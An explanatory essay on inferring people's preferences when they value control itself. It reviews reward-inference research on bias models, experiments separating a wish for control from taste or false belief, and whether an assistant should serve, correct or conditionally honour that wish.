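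Short-sightedness helps an observer infer preferences by making people with different preferences behave differently. Chan and colleagues used a five-by-five icy grid with a hole to avoid, a prize worth 4, and a smaller prize worth either 0 or 1. A person who planned far ahead took a detour around the hole to the larger prize whatever the smaller one was worth, so an observer could learn nothing about the smaller prize's value from her path. A person who looked only five steps ahead went for the smaller prize when it was worth 1, so an observer could infer its value from her path.

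The researchers found the same effect in a simulated motorway merge. The driver cared about speed at one of four levels, and the learner had to infer which. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars at every level, while those who planned three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed. The table gives the average probability that the learner assigned to the true level, calculated from the reported losses. Guessing would give 25%. The last column shows how well a car would drive with the reward that a different learning method inferred, where 0% means no better than going straight on at constant speed and 100% means perfect.

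| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the truth | Score with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 86% |

A known wish for control could be just as useful. Suppose a very consistent driver, with β at 10, has no wish to choose. She takes the app's route practically every time, whether it is one point better than hers or two. If she instead values choosing at 1.5 points and the learner knows this, it can tell the two cases apart, because she takes her own route 99% of the time when the app's is one point better and less than 1% of the time when it is two points better. Her control value gives the learner a known amount to compare with the difference between the routes, but the learner would have to find out that value in some other way.

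### What the wrong model costs

These benefits disappear if the learner assumes the wrong bias. Chan and colleagues compared learners that were given the true bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than differences between the biases did.

In the icy grid, for example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small prize nearby because she never considers the large one further away. The Boltzmann learner assumes she has considered both, so it infers that the small prize is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. An assistant that relied on this inference would keep bringing her small prizes.

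An approximate model of the bias was often good enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. But the biased people were all simulated, each with a single bias. A real person may have several biases at once, as well as wishes that the designer has mistaken for biases.

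Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control, one of the biases in their study, by raising the probability of each possible result to a power n and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. When n is above 1, the person is too confident that the most likely result will happen. When n is below 1, she sees the results as closer to equally likely than they are. The most informative setting was n = 0.1, which describes someone who greatly underestimates how predictable the results of her actions are.

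With this model, a learner could easily mistake the driver's wish to choose for overconfidence. Suppose her route is worth 11 on a clear day and 5 when there is a jam, and it is clear two days out of three, so it is worth 9 on average. The app's route is always worth 10. If n is about 3.46, she believes that her route will be clear 11 days out of 12. It then seems worth 10.5 to her, and she takes it 73% of the time. A learner that can adjust n but has no term for the value of choosing would fit her trips perfectly and conclude that she is overconfident. An assistant would correct her supposed mistake by taking over, and she would lose the choice that she had accepted a worse average route to keep.

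### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that assumed she was impatient might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant might then delete the paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

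Shah and colleagues avoided guessing the bias by having a neural network learn the planner, which links what a person wants to what she does. The network receives a map and a reward and predicts the person's moves. Training adjusts the network, the reward or both until the predictions match what she did. Because any behaviour fits any reward under some planner, the researchers needed further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that the learner is given the reward in some of the tasks or that the person plans almost perfectly. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate perfect planning and then adjusted it to the person.

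They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated people in mazes, using 8,000 demonstrations for each. When the learner knew some of the rewards, it knew them for 7,000 of these. The score is the reward earned by acting on the inferred preferences, as a share of the most anyone could earn:

| What the network assumes or learns | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
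| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting from perfect planning | 85% or 86%, depending on the training method |
| Learns the planner, with neither assumption | −4% or 3%, depending on the training method |

Learning the bias therefore raised scores by up to ten points over the Boltzmann assumption, but using a neural network as the planner reduced accuracy. Shah and colleagues also tested an exact planner that assumed people had no biases and made no random errors. Six of the simulated people made no random errors, though five of them were biased. For all six, the exact planner scored higher than the learned planner, with scores between 87.5% and 98.9%. For the other six, who made random errors, the exact planner scored between 9% and 92%, while the learned planner scored between 79% and 99%. In these mazes, ignoring random error lowered scores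 much more than ignoring bias did.

The experiment also shows that accuracy at predicting moves is a poor measure of how well a method infers preferences. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the network with neither assumption predicted 72% of her moves in rearranged mazes, more than any other method, but the preferences it inferred were nearly useless. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of her moves, but the preferences it inferred scored 98%. Many squares had several equally good moves, which made her moves hard to predict but did not make her goal hard to find.

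The added assumptions determine in advance whether the learner treats a wish for control as a preference or a bias. Suppose the designer specifies that only travel time matters on 7,000 of the driver's trips. She often turns down the faster road on those trips, so the network learns that she overrates her own routes and discounts her choices accordingly on every other trip. If the network instead starts by assuming that she plans perfectly, it will tend to infer that she likes the roads she takes. Shah and colleagues let rewards depend on places but not on actions, so their learner could not represent a wish to choose.

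### Why simplicity doesn't separate goals from biases

To show that absurd explanations of behaviour can be as simple as sensible ones, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that more data could not help. The argument has four steps:

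1. A full explanation consists of a reward and a planner that together produce the person's behaviour. Anyone who has both can generate the behaviour with a few more lines of code.
2. So no explanation can be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour.
3. A few lines of code also turn that description into an absurd explanation. For instance, the reward can be 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner can grab the largest immediate reward.
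4. So absurd explanations are among the simplest ones available.

Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. In the reversed explanation, the commuter wants to be late but always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Because this version is barely longer, giving more weight to shorter programs does almost nothing to favour the sensible one.

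The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation, which would make that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which the operations above are short to write, which is true of ordinary languages. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include many details about how strong each bias is and when it appears. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

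The driver's case is more troubling in practice than the reversed reward. Few designers would build a learner that seriously considered the reversed reward, but people often give both explanations of the driver's behaviour. Her friends might say that she likes to find her own way, which adds 1.5 to the reward whenever she turns down a suggestion. Or they might say that she is stubborn, which adds the same 1.5 to the planner, where it affects her decision without benefiting her. The two programs are almost the same length, so favouring the shorter one hardly helps a learner choose between them. To decide whether to keep the 1.5 or remove it, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observation cannot supply and which is partly a moral choice.

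### When a wrong model still gives a sound answer

A designer who accepts some assumptions will still get details wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best course of action as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires the two rewards to rank every possible course of action in the same order.

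The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, and takes every action at least occasionally. Her errors can otherwise follow any pattern. The model meets the stronger standard only if her choices follow the Boltzmann formula and the learner is wrong about nothing except β. If the learner instead assumes perfect choice, any departure from that assumption can lead it to the wrong best action. This fits the very low scores that Shah and colleagues' exact calculation got with some of the people who made random errors.

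Suppose the designer treats the driver's wish to choose as a bias and wants the learner to infer only the values of the roads. The app's route is the best road, but she takes her own 73% of the time, so she fails the condition and the learner ranks the two roads in the wrong order. If choosing were worth only 0.5 to her, she would take her own route 27% of the time. The learner would then correctly infer that the app's route is better, although it would value her own at 9.5 instead of 9. That error could still matter if the app's route were closed and the app suggested a third road worth 9.3, because the assistant would take her own route, which is worth only 9.

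A control value of 0.5 is 5% of what the app's route is worth, about the average that Freundt and colleagues found with lotteries. If that figure also applied to driving, a learner that ignored the average person's wish to choose would misjudge which of two roads was better only when the roads' values were within about 5% of each other. But the theorem's guarantee has to hold for every possible pair of roads, so even a small control value breaks it.

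Treating the driver's wish as part of the reward removes this error, as long as the learner can distinguish a road she chose from the same road chosen for her. Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on actions, so their framework can include such a term. But the theorem can't be used to decide whether the designer should include it, because it assumes a true reward exists and describes when a learner would find it, while the dispute about the driver is over what her true reward contains.

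Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly any model loses its guarantee if the learner is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or what she thinks her actions lead to. They found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. The guarantee would also fail for a lottery player who thinks that picking the numbers improves her odds, because the learner would be wrong about what she expects from picking them.

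### Do small errors stay small?

Losing the guarantee of an exact answer would matter little if the learner always came close. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of a person leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward. They measured the model's error as the difference between its probabilities for each action and the person's.

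Their first theorem shows that when actions can vary continuously, as steering does, then for any model and any set of observations there is some person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She mostly values low numbers, but she also very strongly values an extremely narrow band of numbers around 1. The band is so narrow that it hardly changes her overall behaviour, but the learner happens to see her pick 1 and concludes that she values high numbers.

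Someone's quirks are very unlikely to match the learner's data so exactly. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules out such cases, and found one called log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising the reward for something makes a person less likely to take an action, raising that reward further won't make them more likely to take it. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be.

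This natural-sounding condition can fail even for sensible people. Hong and colleagues give an example where going up is the best move when a prize is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not in between. Their limits for particular biases are also very loose. When a person has false beliefs about the effects of her actions, the limit on the error in the model includes the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 2,500 when γ is 0.98, as in their grid experiments. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that small errors stay small.

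One experiment tested an illusion of control. A simulated person in a grid could stop at a nearby spot worth 1 or go on past pools of lava to a goal worth 3. Her moves went astray 30% of the time, but she underestimated how often this happened, which made the distant goal more attractive to her. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as her belief became less accurate. Ten people also played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and had a learner infer the pad's position from the program's flights. The learner's error shrank as its model came closer to the way people flew.

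This is reassuring about the value of roads. If the learner leaves out the driver's wish to choose, it overestimates the value of her route by exactly her control value, so a small control value causes a small error. But the theorem covers only the numbers the learner is trying to estimate, which don't include a wish the designer left out. Suppose both routes are worth 10 and choosing is worth 0.5. The learner values her route at 10.5, which is only 5% too high. The assistant then drives that route for her, and she gets 10 instead of the about 10.4 she would average by choosing, a small loss that recurs on every trip.

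Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward once the learner has the right model of the person. This assumption leaves out the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, that two equally accurate models of the person can lead to different rewards. Improving a model's predictions cannot help a designer tell whether a driver is stubborn or likes to choose, because both models make the same predictions.

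### Newer work on bias models

Researchers have since extended bias models to attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) use a driver's actions to infer which objects she tends to notice or overlook. They tested the method on artificial drivers in road scenes that Waymo had recorded. It could help a learner avoid attributing an action to the driver's preferences when she acted that way because she hadn't seen something.

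Some apparent biases may come from the model used to measure them. Psychologists have reported that people learn more from good news than from bad, and more from results that confirm their choices. They found this by fitting a model that gives each kind of news a fixed weight. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports that fitting this model to a simulated learner who follows Bayes' rule, and has no bias, produces the same two biases. Such a learner gives each new result less weight as evidence builds up, just as a tenth exam mark changes a student's average less than a second one does, and the model cannot represent this decline. So a system that infers preferences and can explain unexpected behaviour only as bias may well find bias in someone who is behaving sensibly.

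Biechy and colleagues simulated a user who increasingly dismisses bad results from an option as she becomes surer that it is good. After 1,000 choices, she had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased user, because she often settled on a poor option. This weakens the argument that a long, steady record of choices is evidence against a false belief. A driver who explains away every traffic jam could keep taking her own route, and keep her false belief in it, for years.

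In their simulations, an observer could expose this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it while biased users stayed, so the observer could usually tell them apart within 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues say that such a test would be far too disruptive with real people and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for them. The test also counts everyone who stays with a failing option as biased, including a driver who keeps to her own route because she strongly wants to choose it.

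None of these studies measured a control value. Most of their demonstrators were simulated, and the ten people who played Hong and colleagues' spacecraft-landing game were pursuing the game's goal. Freundt and colleagues measured control values but did not test whether a learner could recover them from ordinary behaviour.

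## Experiments and questions that separate a wish for control from other causes

People who get to choose usually also get better outcomes, so more data of the usual kind would not show whether they value control itself. *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) gives the main reason, which is that people's preferences change from moment to moment and someone who is free to choose can follow the change. Separating the value of choosing from the value of its outcomes requires changing one while holding the other constant.

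### Making the outcomes equal

The most direct method is to let people choose in one condition, choose for them in another, and give them the same results in both. Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, had students open one of two boxes on a screen, 50 times in each condition. The students picked the box themselves in one condition and had to open the one the computer had marked in the other. Each box seemed to hold 1, 3 or 5 points, but the sequence of points was fixed in advance and identical in both conditions. When asked which way they wanted to play a third round, 83% of 163 students preferred to pick for themselves.

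Students did not think they had won more points when they picked, and their estimates of their winnings did not predict their preferences. This is evidence against the explanation that their preferences came from a false belief about the outcome. In another version, 44 students decided on every trial whether to pick, and they picked 78% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 30% to 100%. The overall rate was about the same whether they handed over the choice by clicking a button or by doing nothing for two seconds, so they were not picking just to have something to do.

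However, participants gave up nothing by choosing, so even someone with a very slight preference for it could have chosen every time. These percentages therefore measure how common the preference is but not how strong it is.

To isolate a wish for control, an experiment must also lead people to expect equal outcomes with and without control. In a gambling task that Liljeholm ran with 120 people, players entered a room with two slot machines and either chose between the machines or had to alternate. She set the average payoffs for the two kinds of room to within a cent of each other. But players learned what the machines' tokens were worth only after entering, so they had good reason to expect that being free to switch would earn them more. The model that best fitted their choices included this kind of planning and a separate term for the value of free choice itself. Without the planning,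 that term would have included the benefit players expected from switching.

The equivalent test for the driver is a morning when the car will take her usual road whether she enters the route herself or leaves it to the app, so the two options differ only in who decides. If she is careless, likes the road or overrates it, she should enter the route half the time. If choosing is worth 1.5 to her and β is 2, she should do so 95% of the time.

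This test could miss a real wish for control, because a choice with one possible result may not feel like a choice. When Shoval and colleagues told students to pick boxes as randomly as they could, only 45% wanted to keep picking. In another experiment, the boxes held numbers for an arithmetic exercise, so students had no reason to prefer one box over another, and 52% of 21 students preferred to pick. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from indifference. The samples were small, but if the driver keeps the choice 50% of the time in this test, a learner shouldn't conclude that she would be happy to lose a choice between two different roads.

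### Delivering the preferred outcome without the choice

An experimenter can give people more of what they seem to want while taking away their influence over it. Bucknoff (2021), in *Motivator and Moralizer*, used a computer game in which Xs and Os scroll down the screen and the player moves a cursor to burst the Xs. In the standard game, players burst 59% of the Xs. In a rigged version, 75% burst whatever the player did. After each pair of games, the 26 students said which of the two they would like to play again. They picked the standard game 82% of the time it was offered and the rigged one 29%.

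In an earlier experiment, 20 students compared a game with a jerky cursor to games where the cursor moved smoothly but many of the Xs they hit failed to burst. They preferred the smooth games about 70% of the time, even one in which only 14% of the Xs burst, compared with 24% in the jerky game. Bucknoff noted that they might simply have disliked the jerky cursor, so the later experiment used rigging.

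The students rated performance higher in the standard game (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the rigged one (0.50), so their preference for the standard game doesn't show that they gave up results for control. They may not have noticed that more Xs were bursting in the rigged game, or may not have counted the ones they hadn't hit. In a game of skill, a player probably wants to hit the target, and the rigged game doesn't provide that. The choices were also hypothetical. An experimenter who delivers "the preferred outcome" has to know what it is, and that is often what the experiment was meant to find out.

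The driver's case is easier to test because the app can swap which of the two roads it suggests. Suppose it starts suggesting her usual road, so that she has to refuse the suggestion to take the other one. The values of the roads themselves don't change. If she likes her usual road, or overrates it, she will accept the suggestion 73% of the time. If she wants to choose for herself, she will favour whichever road the app doesn't suggest. Refusing now gets her the better road as well as the 1.5 points, a total of 11.5 against 9 for her usual road, so she will take her usual road less than 1% of the time.

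That result would also fit a woman who dislikes being told what to do but has no particular wish to decide for herself. It also implies that she is better off with the swapped suggestion than she ever was before, so an assistant that maximised her score would learn to make bad suggestions for her to reject.

### Information, stakes and a different decider

Reliable information separates false beliefs from other causes. If the app shows the driver, in a form she trusts, how long each road has taken over the past month, her habits should change only if she had been overrating her road. The information has to address the right belief, though. *Click'n'Roll* distinguishes control over which lottery one plays from control over how the uncertainty is resolved, and finds no illusion of control. A driver could in principle believe that she picks better roads, or that traffic goes better when she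 is the one who sets out in it. A table of journey times would correct only the first belief.

Raising the stakes is better at exposing carelessness than at separating a wish for control from taste or false belief. Suppose everything about the roads counts double because she is driving to an airport. If taste or a false belief explains her choice, she should take her own road 88% of the time. If she values control and that value stays at 1.5, it will no longer outweigh the difference between the roads, and she should take her own road only 27% of the time. But if her control value also doubles, as it roughly did in Bartling and colleagues' business game, the predicted share is 88% here too. Someone who had been inattentive because little was at stake should start taking the better road.

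Charging her for taking her own road doesn't distinguish between taste, false belief and control value, because a one-point fee lowers her chance of taking it to 27% under all three. The fee is still useful for measuring β. Each point divides the odds of her taking her road by exp(β), which is about 7.4 when β is 2, so the learner can work out β and use it to convert her other choices into points.

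Finally, the experimenter can change who or what decides if the driver doesn't. In Freundt and colleagues' experiments, people paid about half as much to avoid having a coin decide for them as to avoid having a stranger decide. If the same held for the driver, and a coin toss picked the same road as the app, her control value would be 0.75 and she would take her own road 38% of the time. If taste or a false belief explained her choice, replacing the app with a coin would make no difference. If she turns down the app's choice but accepts the coin's, the learner can infer something about how she feels towards the app that an average control value would hide.

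The predictions below are shares of trips on her usual road, except where noted. Carelessness means β = 0. Under each of the other readings, her own route is half a point ahead on an ordinary trip.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Carelessness | Taste | False belief | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an ordinary trip) | Everything | 50% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Who enters the route (share of trips where she does) | The road she gets | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
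| The app suggests her road | Both roads' values | 50% | 73% | 73% | Under 1% |
| She learns how good her road is | The roads, the right to choose | 50% | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| The stakes double | Who decides | 50% | 88% | 88% | 27% if d is fixed, 88% if it doubles |
| A coin replaces the app | Both roads' values | 50% | 73% | 73% | 38% |

No row separates all four readings, but the swapped suggestion and the information do so between them.

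### The test for the controlled variable

These interventions resemble a method that the control theorist William Powers developed for finding out what a person is trying to do. His perceptual control theory, set out in a 1973 book, treats purposeful behaviour as control in the engineering sense. A person compares what she perceives with how she wants it to be, and acts to reduce the difference. For example, someone in a shower turns the tap when the water runs cold. She keeps the temperature steady, but her hand movements vary because they have to offset changes caused by other taps in the building.

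*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which quantity a person is controlling and disturbs it. If the person isn't controlling it, it should change as much as the disturbance would normally make it change. If it hardly changes because the person's actions cancelled the disturbance, the observer keeps the guess. Otherwise the observer tries another quantity.

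Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed how badly people do without such a test. In their video, two people hold pens through the ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands and move them over a whiteboard. The demonstrator moves freely. The volunteer has an instruction that viewers don't hear, which is to keep the knot over a dot. Measure each pen's position from where it started, in centimetres, with rightward movements positive. In the researchers' model, the knot's position is the sum of the two pens' positions, and the volunteer's pen settles at

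pen position = gain × (target position − knot position)

The target is 0, and the gain says how strongly the volunteer reacts to an error. With a gain of 19 (a number chosen for illustration), the movements along one line look like this:

| Demonstrator's pen | Volunteer's pen | Knot |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | −5.7 | 0.3 |
| −4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| 8.0 | −7.6 | 0.4 |

The pen travels widely and leaves an elaborate drawing, while the knot barely moves. Viewers looked for the purpose in the drawing. Of 102 people at a university open day, none worked out the instruction. Some thought the volunteer was drawing two kangaroos boxing, and others thought he was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. Online, 13% of 203 people who hadn't seen the video got it right. Telling people to watch the knot made no real difference. Five of 40 succeeded, compared with four of 39 who were told to watch the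 pen.

A preference learner with a reward for pen positions would fail to identify what the person holding the pen wants, as the viewers did. "He wants to mirror the demonstrator" is a more misleading guess, because it predicts the pen's movements almost perfectly. To test it, the observer could tie a thread to the knot and pull it 2 cm to the right while the demonstrator keeps still. If the person is mirroring, he has nothing to respond to, so the knot moves the full 2 cm. If he is controlling the knot, he moves the pen 1.9 cm to the left, and the knot ends up 0.1 cm from the dot.

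The researchers fitted a model whose only goal was to keep the knot at a target position, and it reproduced 97% of the variation in the volunteer's pen movements. The model fitted best when the target was slightly to one side of the dot. They concluded that the volunteer, who saw the board at an angle, was keeping the knot where it *looked* aligned with the dot. So even when an observer has found the right quantity, the person may be controlling how it looks to her.

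The driver may be protecting her arrival time, the road she takes or her ability to decide, among other things. To test whether she cares about arrival time, an experimenter could send her on a ten-minute detour and see whether she makes up the time. To test whether she cares about deciding, the car could set off along her usual road before she says anything. If she cancels the route and then re-enters it, she isn't protecting the road.

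The method has several limits. The observer has to think of the right quantity to test, and may be unable to disturb it separately from quantities that move with it. A person who doesn't resist a disturbance may not care about it, may not have noticed it, or may have no way to counter it. An effective test is also intrusive, because it disturbs things people care about. Most importantly for preference learning, finding a controlled quantity doesn't show that the person values it for itself. The volunteer kept the knot over the dot because someone had told him to. Similarly, a driver who resists every attempt to decide for her may want to choose the road herself only because she thinks the app chooses badly.

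Perceptual control theory is disputed. A discussion of Marken's ideas in The Psychologist raises the question of whether the theory could bring a scientific revolution or is a "radical, but ultimately hollow, idea". The test doesn't depend on the answer, since it assumes only that people counteract changes they mind.

### A learner with a control-value term

A learner could use these ideas with a small change to the standard model. The value of an option to the person becomes

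value = r + e + d × c

where r is how much she likes the road, e is how much she overrates it, d is her control value, and c is 1 if she makes the decision and 0 if she doesn't. She then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with rationality parameter β. Liljeholm's model has the same form, with a term for free choice that each player can value differently. The learner would work as follows.

1. It starts with a prior for each quantity. For d, it can take the range of values that Freundt and colleagues found with lotteries, including the negative ones. It should spread these out further, because driving is not a lottery.
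2. It updates on ordinary trips by Bayes' rule. These tell it about the sum of r, e and d but not how to divide it.
3. For each test it could run, it works out what every remaining explanation predicts and how much the answer would narrow them down on average.
4. It runs the most informative test that is worth the trouble to her, updates, and repeats.
5. It stops when no answer would improve its decisions by more than the next test costs her.

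Suppose carelessness has been ruled out and the other three readings are equally likely. The information expected from each option can be measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Swapping the suggestion gives 0.42 bits, showing her the journey times 0.26, letting her enter a route she would get anyway 0.17, and the coin 0.08. Another ordinary trip gives none, so ten years of commuting have left the probability that she wants to choose at 33%. The learner therefore swaps the suggestion. If she turns down the swapped suggestion, that probability rises to 65%, and after three refusals it is 96%.

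Some of these tests happen by accident. The app will sometimes suggest her usual road because it is quickest that day. A learner that logs each suggestion and her response can use these cases as swapped-suggestion tests without staging them. It has to account for traffic, because her road is unusually good on those days.

### What it costs in data

Three trips are enough only because the example assumes that just one of the three explanations is true. A real driver may like her road a little, overrate it a little and enjoy choosing a little. If each is worth half a point, she will take her road on 27% of trips when the app suggests it and on 50% after seeing the journey times, and she will enter the route herself 73% of the time when doing so makes no difference. In principle, these percentages and a fee to fix β are enough to recover all three amounts. But even if β is known, 100 trips of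 the last kind would give her control value only to within about 0.2 points. Ten trips would give it only to within about 0.7, which is too imprecise to rule out that she places no value on control.

Liljeholm's simulations are a similar reason for caution. She generated 1,000 artificial gamblers with known settings, had each make 1,000 choices of room, and tried to recover the settings from the choices. The recovered value of free choice correlated with the true one at 0.62 or higher, depending on the model. Estimates with that accuracy are useful for ranking people but imprecise for any one person, and her human participants made only 48 such choices each. A practical system would have to pool data from many users to estimate how control values are distributed, then start each person's estimate at the average and let their choices move it only gradually.

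The benefit of testing is also limited. An assistant that tells the driver how the roads compare and then lets her choose already averages 10.20 points a trip across the three readings, and one that knew the true reading could average 10.29. If a test annoyed her by one point, it would take about 12 trips to make up the loss. Tests should therefore be rare and cause little annoyance, and many users will never be worth testing.

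A person's control value may also change while the learner measures it. Shoval and colleagues found that 73% of people who had only read about the box task wanted to choose, compared with 83% of those who had played it, and they argue that choosing is itself enjoyable. The share was 66% among students who had to remember numbers while they played. So a driver who has just been making choices may want to choose more than usual, and a driver distracted by arguing children may want to choose less.

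### Why not just ask her?

Asking a question is easier than observing a hundred trips, and some questions work reasonably well. Enjoyment was the best predictor in the box experiments. Students who said they had enjoyed picking more than being told what to pick were more likely to want to pick again, but enjoyment explained only about 15% of the variation in their preferences.

Other answers were misleading. In the version where students decided on every trial, the 39% who said afterwards that they didn't mind who chose had picked for themselves 69% of the time. People who had just picked boxes themselves and people who had just opened the marked ones reported about the same sense of control (4.8 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale). A clear difference appeared only after people had tried both conditions, and Shoval and colleagues suspect it arose because people could then guess what the researchers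 were interested in. Asking the driver "do you feel in control?" could have the same problem, especially if the app has just taken something away from her.

People can be wrong even about whether they made a choice. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, participants quickly chose one of several options in their heads before one was highlighted at random on a screen. When the highlight came soon after they thought they had decided, they reported having chosen that option more often than chance allows. If people can mistake a later event for their own earlier decision, their explanations of why they made a choice also deserve some caution.

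Questions about beliefs are safer than questions about motives, because the learner can compare the answers with the facts. It can ask how long she thinks her road takes, preferably before she sets off, so that her choice doesn't influence her answer. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In one experiment with three identical boxes, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for percentages and others whether their box was more, less or equally likely to win. Among people who had chosen their box, 17% gave it better odds than the others when asked for percentages, but only 5% did so when they could tick "equally likely".

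The tests can show that a driver gives up a better road to make the decision herself. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, her behaviour alone can't show whether she wants to do this or has a habit she would rather be rid of. Honest and accurate answers would not settle the question either, because she may not know.

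## Whether an assistant should serve, ignore or correct the wish to feel in control

Suppose the tests show that the driver takes a worse road because she wants to decide for herself. How the assistant should then act is partly a moral question. One view is that feeling in control is part of a good life, so the assistant should serve the wish as it would any other. Another is that the wish distorts people's choices, so the assistant should work out what they would want without it. A compromise is to serve the wish only if the person endorses it after learning what they are giving up.

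The driver is a fairly easy case, so it helps to test each view on the man who keeps checking his front door and on a diner who would pay not to choose. Suppose the diner would pick a dish worth 10 to him and an assistant would pick one worth 9.5, but having to choose makes him worse off by 0.9. That is 9% of the better dish's value, the average among the people in Freundt and colleagues' online experiment who paid to avoid choosing.

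### Serving the wish as part of welfare

The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer define procedural utility as what people gain from how a decision is made, apart from its result. Self-employed people, for example, tend to be more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours. In self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan count autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and close relationships.

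The best argument for serving the wish is that there is no obvious reason to exclude it from what the driver values. If she took the slower road for its view of the sea, nobody would call her pleasure in the view a distortion. If she enjoys choosing, she gets 10.4 on average when the assistant lets her choose and 10 when it takes over and picks the better road.

This view also suits the diner, whose control value is negative. He gets 9.5 if the assistant orders and 9.1 if he has to order. That is compatible with Deci and Ryan's theory, because they define autonomy as acting willingly, and a person can willingly let someone else order.

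The door-checker is a much harder case. Earlier, each check inconvenienced him by 1 and comforted him by 0.95, so he stopped after three. Now suppose an assistant lets him check the lock on his phone, which lowers the inconvenience to 0.1. Every further look then leaves him at least 0.85 better off, so on this view the assistant should encourage him to look at his phone all day. A defender of the view can reply that the comfort wouldn't last, since repeated checking makes people trust their memory less. That seems right, but it means an assistant has to predict how reassurance will affect the person as well as add up the moments of it.

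### Removing the wish to find the true preference

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) named a common method in behavioural economics "preference purification". The economist observes a choice, identifies the errors behind it, and reconstructs what the person would have chosen with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. The economist then uses the reconstructed preference as the measure of what is good for that person.

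This approach is clearly appealing for the door-checker, who wishes he could stop. An assistant that treated every check as evidence of what he wants would be supporting his compulsion. The approach also works well for a driver who merely overrates the road she chose, since she would presumably want to know.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the method because it assumes that each person contains a rational agent with settled preferences, and that faulty psychology distorts its choices. They think psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. Suppose a customer in a cafeteria picks cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect knowledge and self-control, he might still fancy whatever he saw first. That isn't a mistake in reasoning, so correcting for mistakes needn't reveal a true preference between cake and fruit.

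The driver's case supports their criticism. Even with full information about both roads and unlimited willpower, she might enjoy choosing just as much. To remove the 1.5 from her preferences, the designer must first decide that enjoying a choice is an error, which is the same decision as coding it as a bias instead of a reward. Purification gets the diner wrong too. It removes his dislike of choosing, which leaves his own pick worth 10 and the assistant's 9.5, so the assistant hands him the menu. He still dislikes choosing, so he ends up with 9.1.

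An assistant can still correct plain factual mistakes. It can tell someone that a café has closed without a theory of what they would prefer if they were perfectly rational.

### Serving the wish once the person knows the cost

An assistant could tell the driver that her road is usually a point worse and ask whether she wants to keep choosing. If she says yes, it leaves her alone. This is close to the policy that did best when the assistant didn't know why she took her own road. The assistant doesn't need a theory of her true preferences to do this, and it respects her right to decide whether her habit is a pleasure or a nuisance.

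The door-checker might agree in the evening that one check is enough. The assistant could then save a photograph of the locked door each morning and decline to send it more than once. The diner would say he is happy to let the assistant order, and it would not need to ask again for months.

| | Serve the wish | Remove it | Serve it if the person endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Leaves her the choice | Drives the better road | Tells her the cost and does as she asks |
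| Door-checker | Makes checking easier, unless it predicts the harm | Tells him to leave after one check | Keeps to a limit he agreed to when calm |
| Diner | Orders for him | Hands him the menu | Asks once, then orders |

This position gives the most sensible answers in all three cases, but it has problems. The door-checker may endorse his limit in the evening and reject it at the door, so somebody has to decide which decision to follow. There is more reason to follow the evening one because he isn't overcome by doubt when he makes it, but an assistant that always preferred people's calm opinions to their present ones would be hard to overrule. He should at least be able to cancel the agreement, perhaps after a short delay.

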